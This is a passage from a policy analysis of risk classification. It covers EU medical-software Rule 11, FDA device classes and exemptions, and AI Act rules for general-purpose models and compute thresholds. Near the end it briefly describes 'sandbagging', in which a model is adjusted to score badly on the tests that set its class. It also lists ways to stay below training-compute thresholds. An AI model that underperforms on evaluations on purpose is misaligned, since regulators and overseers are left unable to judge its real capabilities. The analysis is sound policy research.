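In February 2020, Babylon replied publicly that Watkins had run about 2,400 tests and found 20 genuine errors, which it had corrected. Those figures don't measure how often the chatbot was wrong for ordinary patients, because Watkins chose the cases. A notified body would have demanded evidence of accuracy before the product went on sale, but instead an unpaid critic tested it afterwards. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, wrote to Watkins in December 2020 that his concerns were valid and that it shared them, but it did not publicly require a higher class for the chatbot. In 2022, the British government said it would change the classification rules for software to follow the IMDRF's approach. Babylon collapsed in 2023.

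Babylon's class was probably correct under the rules of the time, so the rules were at fault. The best-known dispute under Rule 11 is about a firm's own choice of class. Dermanostic, a German company, sold an app much like the first version of the skin app above and certified it as class I. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm, its rival OnlineDoctor sued Dermanostic under competition law. The Regional Court of Hamburg found on 10 January 2024 that the app did not belong in class IIa or above, as Taylor Wessing (2024) reports. On 20 June 2024, the city's Higher Regional Court reversed this and ruled that Dermanostic could not offer the app without a certificate for at least class IIa.

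Under the appeal judges' broad reading of Rule 11, an app that passes on photographs and answers provides information for a diagnosis, even if it doesn't analyse anything. CMS's *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany*, another law firm's guide, warns that this reading could leave class I with little purpose. OpenRegulatory, which advises makers of medical software, criticises both the court and the defendant for overlooking the official EU guidance, which lists telemedicine systems among the communication systems that are not medical devices. Lawyers and judges thus disagreed on whether the app was not a medical device at all, belonged in class I, or belonged in class IIa or higher. Given that disagreement, an honest mistake by Dermanostic is at least as plausible as strategic misclassification.

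Dermanostic's choice still led to a ban on sales. Such a ban can hurt a small firm more than a fine, because it lasts until the firm obtains a certificate or changes its product. Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue* reports that the ban did not cover a modified version of the app, and Dermanostic's *Medical Device* now describes the current version as class IIa.

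The lawsuit also shows how a law can make violations more likely to be detected without more inspectors. A competitor knows the market, can read a product's published purpose and has a motive to complain. But it will pursue its rivals whether or not their products are dangerous. DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit*, an article on a website for health professionals, points out that OnlineDoctor did not yet have a class IIa certificate either. OnlineDoctor relied on transitional rules for products already on the market, and the article suggests that the company may have been using device law to attack a competitor.

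### What the move to class IIa cost

Rule 11 moved most medical software from self-certification to outside assessment by notified bodies. These bodies had seen little medical software, and according to Bristows, it overloaded them when the regulation took effect. The shortage of notified bodies affected all kinds of device. In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission acknowledges that there were very few at first, which created bottlenecks. By December 2025, there were 51. A new certificate has commonly taken 13 to 18 months, during which a start-up can't sell its product.

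To prevent shortages, legislators let makers keep selling many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028. Software that was in class I under the old directive but belongs in a higher class under Rule 11 can stay on the market until 31 December 2028, if its maker met certain deadlines and doesn't significantly change its design or purpose. Some products will therefore move to the higher class more than seven years after the rule took effect. The exemption also discourages improvement, since a maker that substantially rewrites a faulty algorithm loses the exemption.

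The Commission evaluated the device laws and found that they had made devices safer and increased transparency, but at "high and often disproportionate" cost. It also found that some innovative and niche devices had become harder to obtain. About 90% of companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, and fixed costs burden them most. The evaluation covered everything from sticking plasters to heart valves, so it can't show how much safer the move to class IIa made software.

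Manufacturers argue that Rule 11 puts software in too high a class. *MDR/IVDR revision* (2026), a position paper by the device makers' association MedTech Europe, urges legislators to streamline the rules quickly. Bristows objects more specifically that the class depends on how bad an outcome could be and ignores how likely it is. Because Rule 11 applies to any harm that a decision "may cause", a remote possibility of death could put a program in class III. The rule also gives little weight to how much the doctor relies on the software.

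That criticism is fair for the hay fever app. It is less convincing for software that deals with fatal diseases, because the maker would have to estimate the missing probability. Banks that estimated their own default rates reported figures that were too low, and a start-up with no patients yet has even less data than a bank. A better remedy would be to put the three lowest cases of the IMDRF's table in class I, since that requires no estimate of probability.

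### The proposed new Rule 11

On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the device laws that included a new Rule 11. Medical software would be in class I unless one of three exceptions applied:

- It would be in class III if its output is for a critical situation with a risk of causing death or irreversible deterioration.
- It would be in class IIb if its output is for a serious situation with a risk of causing serious deterioration or a surgical intervention, or if it drives clinical management in a critical situation.
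- It would be in class IIa if its output is for a non-serious situation, if it drives clinical management in a serious situation, or if it informs clinical management in a critical or serious one.

Law firms disagree about the effect. Gleiss Lutz expects medical software to generally be in class I, which it calls a fundamental change. Baker McKenzie also expects lower classes for some software (*The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic*, 2025). Bristows thinks nothing covered by the rule would move to a lower class. A Commission official told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the aim was to match the classes to clinical risk and avoid moving software into higher classes.

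The wording supports Bristows. Critical, serious and non-serious situations cover every patient, and the third exception puts even software for non-serious situations in class IIa. If the terms keep the meaning they have in the IMDRF's table, all nine cases stay in their current classes, and the hay fever app still needs a notified body. Only the change from "may cause" to "a risk of causing" could lower the class of some software, since risk usually includes probability, but whether it does would depend on later guidance.

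COCIR reaches the same conclusion as Bristows and raises a second problem. If legislators did reopen class I, its boundary might depend on whether software "informs" or "drives" a doctor's decision. COCIR says that manufacturers, who write the statement of intended purpose, would be free to write "informing", and that this creates "obvious scope for strategic positioning". COCIR is a trade association with little reason to exaggerate how easily its own members could game a rule, so its warning deserves weight.

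COCIR would replace the distinction with a test of whether a health professional oversees the output:

| | Non-serious situation | Serious situation | Critical situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No professional oversight | I | IIb | III |
| Professional oversight | I | IIa | IIa |

Under this proposal, the version of the skin app that scores lesions for a doctor would be in class IIa, and the version for patients would be in class III. COCIR argues that an authority can check whether a professional reviews the output, and is able to reject it, before anyone acts on it. But the manufacturer would write the instructions that require the review, and COCIR itself says that oversight must be more than a formality. Under the Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human approval does not lower a system's class.

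Experiments suggest that the Commission is right to be cautious. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80% of the images when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. All 27 were qualified professionals who could reject the suggestions, so they would formally have met COCIR's test.

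The revision has not yet become law. Parliament's health committee kept most of the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026. The Council adopted its own position on 8 December, and the two institutions must still agree on a common text. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's version would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. Its members include notified bodies, which earn money from those checks. The association proposes lighter and cheaper checks for makers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of a general cut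 in requirements.

### High-risk devices on the lighter route

In the United States, the FDA was responsible for the largest documented failure. When Congress created the three classes in 1976, it let makers of class III device types already on the market use the 510(k) route until the FDA either required premarket approval for the type or moved it to a lower class. Congress ordered the agency to finish this work in 1990, but GAO found in 2009 that it still had not done so.

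Between October 2002 and September 2007, the FDA cleared 228 submissions for class III devices by resemblance, covering 24 device types, and gave 170 original premarket approvals. This lighter route therefore accounted for 57% of the new class III submissions it let onto the market. GAO found that these devices were more likely than class I or class II devices to be implantable, to sustain life or to pose a significant risk. By October 2008, the FDA had moved four of the 24 types to class II, and makers could still use the lighter route for the other 20.

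The devices were in the correct class, but being in that class did not trigger the duties Congress had attached to it. This could happen without any manufacturer misdescribing a device.

Metal-on-metal hip joints were among the 24 types. The FDA cleared one of them, DePuy's ASR XL, in 2005. DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Ardaugh and colleagues (2013) traced the ASR XL's chain of predicates through 95 devices over more than five decades. Premarket approval would normally have required a clinical study of the device, though that might not have caught the defect.

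The FDA agreed with GAO's recommendation but acted slowly. Cardiovascular Business' *GAO says FDA needs stricter policies for some device approvals, recalls* reports GAO's later estimate that the FDA had cleared about 67 more submissions for such devices after the 2009 report. The FDA did not require premarket approval for automated external defibrillators until 2015 or for metal-on-metal hips until 2016. A list entry can thus stay wrong for 40 years when correcting it takes a separate rule for each device type and nobody enforces the deadline.

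GAO's figures also raise doubts about the classes themselves. A quarter of the class II submissions that the FDA cleared were for devices that its databases marked as implantable, life-sustaining or posing a significant risk. Some of these devices may be safe enough with special controls, because a dangerous device can have well-understood risks. But a scoring formula with a minimum score for implants would at least have required someone to justify each exception.

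### The American exemption for software that advises clinicians

The FDA has now authorised well over 1,000 AI-enabled devices, nearly all of them by the 510(k) route. Other medical software never reaches the agency, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some programs that support clinicians' decisions out of the legal definition of a device. Such a program must meet all four of these conditions:

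1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern from a monitoring device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not primarily rely on the software.

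The skin app that scores lesions fails the first condition because it analyses an image, even if a doctor checks its scores carefully. A program that takes a doctor's written description of the same lesion, such as "asymmetrical, eight millimetres, changing colour", and suggests a referral might qualify. The maker could not avoid the condition by splitting the app into one program that describes the photograph and another that judges the description, because the first program would still analyse an image.

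The fourth condition is much harder to verify. An inspector can see whether a program explains its recommendations, but not whether a doctor reads the explanations. The maker decides for itself whether its program meets the conditions. Unlike a provider using the AI Act's exception, it does not have to register the program or file its reasoning. The FDA can bring a program back under the device rules if it finds that using the program would probably have serious consequences for health, but it first has to learn that the program exists.

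Sepsis software shows how unclear the boundary was. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had not obtained FDA clearance for it. After hospitals had adopted the model, independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan (Wong et al., 2021). It missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The FDA's guidance of September 2022 explained that software warning of time-critical conditions such as sepsis is a device. In April 2024, the FDA reviewed the evidence for a sepsis tool from another company, Prenosis, and authorised it as a class II device before it went on sale.

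The FDA replaced the 2022 guidance in January 2026. Under the earlier version, software that gave a doctor a list of options could qualify for the exemption, but software that gave a single recommendation could not. A maker could have tried to qualify by adding a second option that no sensible doctor would choose. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This removes the reason to add an unsuitable option, but the maker now judges whether only one is appropriate. Such software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse the policy without new legislation.

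Makers can also describe a product that needs clearance differently to the FDA and to customers. Clark and colleagues (2023) compared the marketing of 119 software-enabled devices with the summaries of their FDA clearances. For 15 of them, the marketing promoted AI that the clearance did not cover, and another eight cases were debatable.

In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimated the wearer's blood pressure. WHOOP maintained that this was a wellness feature, not a medical one. The FDA replied that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a device and needed authorisation. In January 2026, the agency revised its separate guidance on wellness products, which gave WHOOP much of what it had wanted. Some wristbands that estimate blood pressure can now stay outside the device rules if their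 makers don't promote them for diagnosis or treatment.

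## General-purpose models with no fixed use

A company can keep a wristband outside US medical device rules by not promoting its blood pressure estimates for diagnosis. The company behind a general assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can sell it without naming any particular use. The same assistant might suggest a recipe, rank 30 job applicants for a manager and tell a man with chest pain whether to call an ambulance.

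Fixed lists and scoring formulas both depend on knowing what an AI system will be used for. Annex III lists uses, such as filtering job applications, and Canada's questionnaire rates the decision that a system helps to make. A general-purpose AI model can perform many distinct tasks, and firms can build it into many products, so it has no fixed use and makes no particular decision when it goes on the market. A regulator can give the model a class anyway, assign it a use based on its maker's description, or judge it by other facts, such as how much computing power was used to train it.

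### Cases that nobody has listed

Every scheme needs a default class, the class of a case that no list entry or rule mentions. Regulators of devices, banks and AI have chosen very different ones:

| Scheme | Default class | Who has to act to change it |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Class III, the highest | The maker, with evidence |
| Bank assets under the standardised approach | Usually a risk weight of 100% | The Basel Committee or national legislators |
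| AI systems in the EU | Not high-risk | The Commission or EU legislators |

American law puts a new type of medical device in class III, however harmless it looks, unless it resembles a device already on the market. The maker can file a "De Novo" request for class I or II, as the maker of DermaSensor did, but it has to supply the evidence. This default encourages firms to produce data. It also encourages them to claim that a device resembles an old one, because the FDA charges less to review a 510(k) notification, which makes that claim, than a De Novo request. In the year to September 2026, the fees were $26,067 and $173,782. Firms also have a reason to let a competitor go first, because once the FDA grants a De Novo request, every competitor can use the new device as a predicate, the existing device that a 510(k) compares a new one to.

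The banks' default risk weight of 100% is the same as the weight for an ordinary loan to an unrated company. A bank has a reason to ask for a lower weight when a new asset is unusually safe, but it gains by not drawing attention to one that is unusually risky. The Basel Committee addressed one risky case in 2022 by agreeing on a weight of 1,250% for bitcoin and similar assets. At the basic 8% capital requirement, a bank would need 100 of capital for every 100 of bitcoin, compared with 8 under the default.

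The EU puts AI systems in its most lenient class by default. The European Commission says on its AI Act help pages that systems outside the prohibited, high-risk and transparency classes have no duties under the Act, and that such systems were expected to make up about 85% of the total when it prepared its proposal. This default rewards firms for selling something new or describing their product vaguely. It also discourages them from reporting dangers, because a firm that reported a danger in its unlisted product would give the Commission evidence for listing it.

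The better default depends on how many new products are dangerous. Suppose 100 new kinds of AI product appear, ten of them are dangerous, and high-risk duties cost 300,000 per product. A strict default would waste 27 million on the 90 harmless ones. If the duties prevented all the harm, the strict default would be worth it only if each dangerous product would otherwise cause more than 2.7 million of harm before legislators listed it. That much harm is plausible for a product with millions of users, but not for most software.

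A strict default also needs a rule for what it covers. New types of medical device start in class III, but whether a product counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it for. The default therefore does not apply to a general assistant that its maker does not promote for medicine.

### A chatbot that gives a device's answers

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave two general models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, the FDA's criteria for software that supports clinicians without being a device, and told them to stay within those criteria. Both models did so on questions about preventive care. In emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and about half of Llama-3's went beyond the criteria, for instance by recommending a specific diagnosis or treatment. Under the FDA guidance in force at the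 time, software that did this in a time-critical emergency was a device.

The advice was medically appropriate, so the study is not evidence that the chatbots harmed anyone. It tested two models, both now old, on scripted cases. But it does show that a product's class may not reflect its behaviour at all. If a company had sold the same answers as an emergency adviser for patients, its product would probably have started in class III.

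A regulator could close this gap by testing outputs instead of reading manuals, as authorities can under the EU's ban on "nudification" apps. This would be much harder in medicine, because few people would want a chatbot to give no help with a severe allergic reaction.

### When a broad description counts as a listed purpose

The EU regulates an AI assistant separately from the model underneath it. According to the European Commission, a model becomes an AI system once someone adds components such as a user interface. The European Parliament says the rules for systems are based on their risks, and the rules for general-purpose models on their capabilities.

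Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This holds especially when the system's abilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. As elsewhere in the guidelines, excluding those uses only in the terms of service is not enough.

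Consider three companies that sell the same assistant:

- The first advertises it as "an assistant for all your work" and excludes nothing. Its assistant is high-risk.
- The second forbids use in hiring in its terms of service, but its website shows a recruiter ranking candidates. Its assistant is also high-risk.
- The third presents the assistant in all its materials as a tool for writing and programming, and rules out the listed uses each time. Its assistant is not high-risk.

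Yew and colleagues predicted that exam-marking software would be relabelled as a general-purpose product. Paragraph 12 would also defeat that tactic. Slaughter and May, a law firm, suggests that providers of broadly applicable systems may want to review their sales materials and terms of use.

But the paragraph could also put a great many products in the high-risk class. A two-person firm whose web page says only "ask it anything" would have a high-risk system and might have to test it for marking exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims. Hardly any firm would do that, so most would presumably state that their products are not for such uses. The paragraph concerns what providers write and does not require them to block the uses they exclude.

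Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines also fits poorly with the Act's definitions. The guidelines separate a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which by definition lies outside that purpose, but Paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. A provider could argue that a use it never mentioned is at most foreseeable misuse. The Commission could answer that a provider offering a tool for everything has mentioned every use, and a court would have to decide between them.

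### Who answers for the use

In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper argues that the user of a multi-purpose assistant decides what to do with it, and so defines its intended purpose and may have to take on the provider's duties. The wording of the Act counts against this, because it defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends. The practical argument is stronger, because when a manager asks an assistant to rank job applicants, only the manager knows that the ranking will decide who gets an interview. DLA Piper concedes that paragraph 12 complicates its view, because it creates a presumption against broadly marketed systems.

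According to the European Commission's summary of Article 25 of the Act, a deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

The changed-purpose rule covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so whether it applies can depend on which uses the provider excluded. For example, a company with 40 employees might paste 30 CVs into an assistant and ask for a ranking. If the provider did not exclude hiring, the assistant is already high-risk under paragraph 12, and the company is only a deployer, with much lighter duties. If the provider consistently excluded hiring, the company may have changed the purpose and become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a quality management system and technical documentation for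 software it didn't build.

A small company is unlikely to do that to sort 30 CVs, and an inspector would rarely find out. It is also unclear whether typing a request into a chat window changes a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

Article 25 gives providers another reason to exclude high-risk uses. Normally, the original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. But an original provider that has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one does not have to hand over its documentation. Such an exclusion can therefore move the duties to a customer and leave that customer without the documentation it needs to meet them.

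Providers lose sales when they exclude high-risk uses. DLA Piper notes that many providers promote their general assistants for recruitment, legal research and public sector decisions, and a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk class would have to give up that marketing. A provider might instead sell two products, a general assistant that excludes hiring and a recruitment edition that meets the high-risk duties. This would be a good result as long as recruiters bought the recruitment edition rather than using the general assistant.

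### Agents that acquire a use as they work

An AI agent plans a task and carries it out with tools such as email, databases or a web browser, with little human involvement between steps. The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission considers the existing definitions sufficient to cover them, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the agent, and different companies may be responsible for each.

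Some argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect, and hardly at all on its design. An agent that screens CVs and drafts rejection emails is high-risk. One that answers customers' questions and processes refunds is normally not, but it becomes high-risk if a company uses it in credit decisions.

Classifying a system by its intended use works when someone chooses the task in advance. Suppose the owner of a small business tells an email agent to clear an inbox of 200 messages. Twelve are job applications, and the agent turns down eight. It has filtered job applications, although neither the provider nor the owner chose that use. A risk class that the provider assigned before the sale would miss this, and so would one that the owner assigned before giving the instruction.

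Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. This list is easier to check than a statement of purpose, because an inspector can see which accounts and tools the agent has permission to use. It can also rule out some uses, since an agent that can only read a calendar can't reject an applicant. But for an agent with a web browser and an email account, the list would cover nearly everything a person can do online.

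They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. For such an agent, a single classification before sale would not be enough, even if it were correct when it was made. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future work, according to Uuk.

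### Scoring an assistant on the Canadian scale

A scoring formula can take many factors into account, but it is still hard to apply to a product with many uses. In Canada's questionnaire, 60 of the 169 risk points come from the decision and impact areas, which cover what the system helps to decide and how badly this could affect people. These questions can't be answered for a general assistant on a civil servant's computer until someone uses it for something.

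Suppose that an assistant scores 45 points for its project, system, algorithm and data, and that these stay the same for every use. (In reality the data score would vary too.) The result then depends on what the officials assume:

| Assumption | Decision and impact points | Total | Share of maximum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use unknown, lowest score for each question | 0 | 45 | 27% | II |
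| Recommends which disability claims to refuse | 45 | 90 | 53% | III |
| Worst answer to every question | 60 | 105 | 62% | III |

A department that scored the assistant once, before anyone used it, would get Level II and would not need a human decision-maker. If an official then used it on disability claims, the level should be III. Scoring every assistant for its riskiest possible use would fix that, but would also put one that only tidies up meeting notes in Level III.

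An assistant licensed for general office work falls outside the Canadian directive until an official uses it to assess a claim. That official may not know about the questionnaire, so the department might never score the assistant. A score for a general-purpose product would need to rate things known before anyone uses it, such as its abilities, its tools and the number of its users.

### A number for the model, then a judgement

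EU rules require all providers of general-purpose models to document certain information, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with biological weapons.

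Article 51 sets the criteria for this stricter class, starting with the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 317 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about 12 days.

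The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure:

1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.
2. With the notification, it may argue that, exceptionally, its model does not present systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
3. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.
4. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.
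5. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but needs new reasons.

The Commission bases designations on the seven criteria in Annex XIII. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that only one of them concerns compute. Three criteria describe how the developer built the model: the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the training data and the training compute. Two describe what the model can do, through its types of input and output and its results on tests, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The other two concern reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission also considers the number of registered end users.

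Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria, and neither does Article 7, which lists the factors for adding uses to Annex III. The threshold in Article 51, 10^25 training operations, mostly determines who has to make the argument. The provider must show that a model above the threshold is harmless, while the Commission must show that a model below it isn't. Providers therefore benefit from staying just below the threshold, although this doesn't guarantee that their models will escape classification.

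ESM3, a model that designs proteins, shows why the Commission's judgement is useful. Its developer used about 10^24 operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate it anyway, partly because of its unusual inputs and outputs. A formula based on compute alone would give ESM3 the same classification as a chatbot trained with the same amount of compute.

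Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm blog, reports that the Commission's guidelines let a provider use evidence about capabilities to contest the presumption that a model over the computing threshold has high-impact capabilities. This should help when a model over the threshold is no longer among the most advanced. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* notes that the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, while the threshold stays the same. GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, is over the threshold but now far behind the best models. Its provider could argue that its capabilities no longer qualify.

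### How many models cross the threshold

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have published the list, and no designation or successful rebuttal seems to be public. The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026.

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models that developers had probably trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it could not rule out. Its list stops around mid-2025, so the current total is certainly higher.

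Many of Epoch AI's figures are rough because developers often do not disclose how much compute they used. For some models, Epoch AI estimated compute from scores on standard tests. For models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the method put it at 1.5 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. Such estimates are too rough to determine whether developers stop training just short of the threshold.

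American states have chosen a higher number and added a test of the company's size:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Start | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

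The revenue test spares small developers, and a large company would find it hard to hide its revenue. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a well-funded start-up could train a very capable model before it sold anything. California's law at least applies some duties to all developers above the compute threshold, whatever their revenue. It also counts the operations used for later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Unlike the EU's rules, it includes no power to designate a model below the threshold.

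The higher threshold covers far fewer models. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 among the models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one, and more than 200 by 2030. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028.

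### What training compute misses

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse way to identify the most capable models as technology improves. Each year, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so the class comes to include ordinary models. Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with about 3.7 × 10^23, far below the threshold. A comment quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons mentions both effects and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that advanced capabilities can come from less compute.

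The European Commission can change the EU AI Act's thresholds without a new law. The Act requires it to amend them, and to add benchmarks, when necessary to reflect the state of the art (ai-act-law.eu). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends this kind of power on the grounds that any fixed threshold will go out of date.

The Commission has been slow to update the threshold for "systemic" AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission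 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Raising the threshold without improving the criteria would mean that more models are classified by judgement, a method nobody has yet tried.

The EU threshold also leaves out the computation a model uses when it answers, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. A developer could stay below the threshold by training a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, then let it work on each hard problem a hundred times longer than usual. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list this among four ways to get advanced capabilities while staying below a training threshold. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an existing one.

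Legislators can close some of these routes by defining the total more broadly. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model trained to imitate a covered model's outputs, if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The computation a model uses to answer is harder to include, because it depends on how customers use the model and can change every day.

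Another objection is that regulators have to trust the compute figures developers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that neither the EU nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify those figures, or to confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. Yew and colleagues add that a developer could spread training over many devices in different places, which would make total compute difficult to measure and give the developer an excuse for not knowing it. Uuk reports that campaigners and researchers made a similar complaint in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, asking the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims about compute and test results.

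Testing capabilities directly would avoid some of these problems, but developers can game tests too. Yew and colleagues describe "sandbagging", in which a developer adjusts a model to do badly on the tests that decide its class. Regulators also can't run such tests until a model exists, whereas a developer knows before training begins roughly how much compute it will use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* defends compute thresholds as an objective measure that allows early action, but concedes that compute is only an indirect sign of risk.

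That defence is convincing if the number only selects which models to examine. It then does the same job as the severity screen that Gasiola and colleagues favour for AI systems. The number is also harder to fake than a bank's estimate of default risk, because running 10,000 chips for 12 days leaves purchase records and electricity bills, and many employees know about it.

Small models are the weak point, because their developers have nothing to report and the Commission has to discover for itself when one is unusually capable. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, which lets people who work with AI providers report suspected violations, may give it some help. But a developer that stays below 10^25 operations and has not been designated is not violating the rules for systemic risk, so its employees may see nothing to report.
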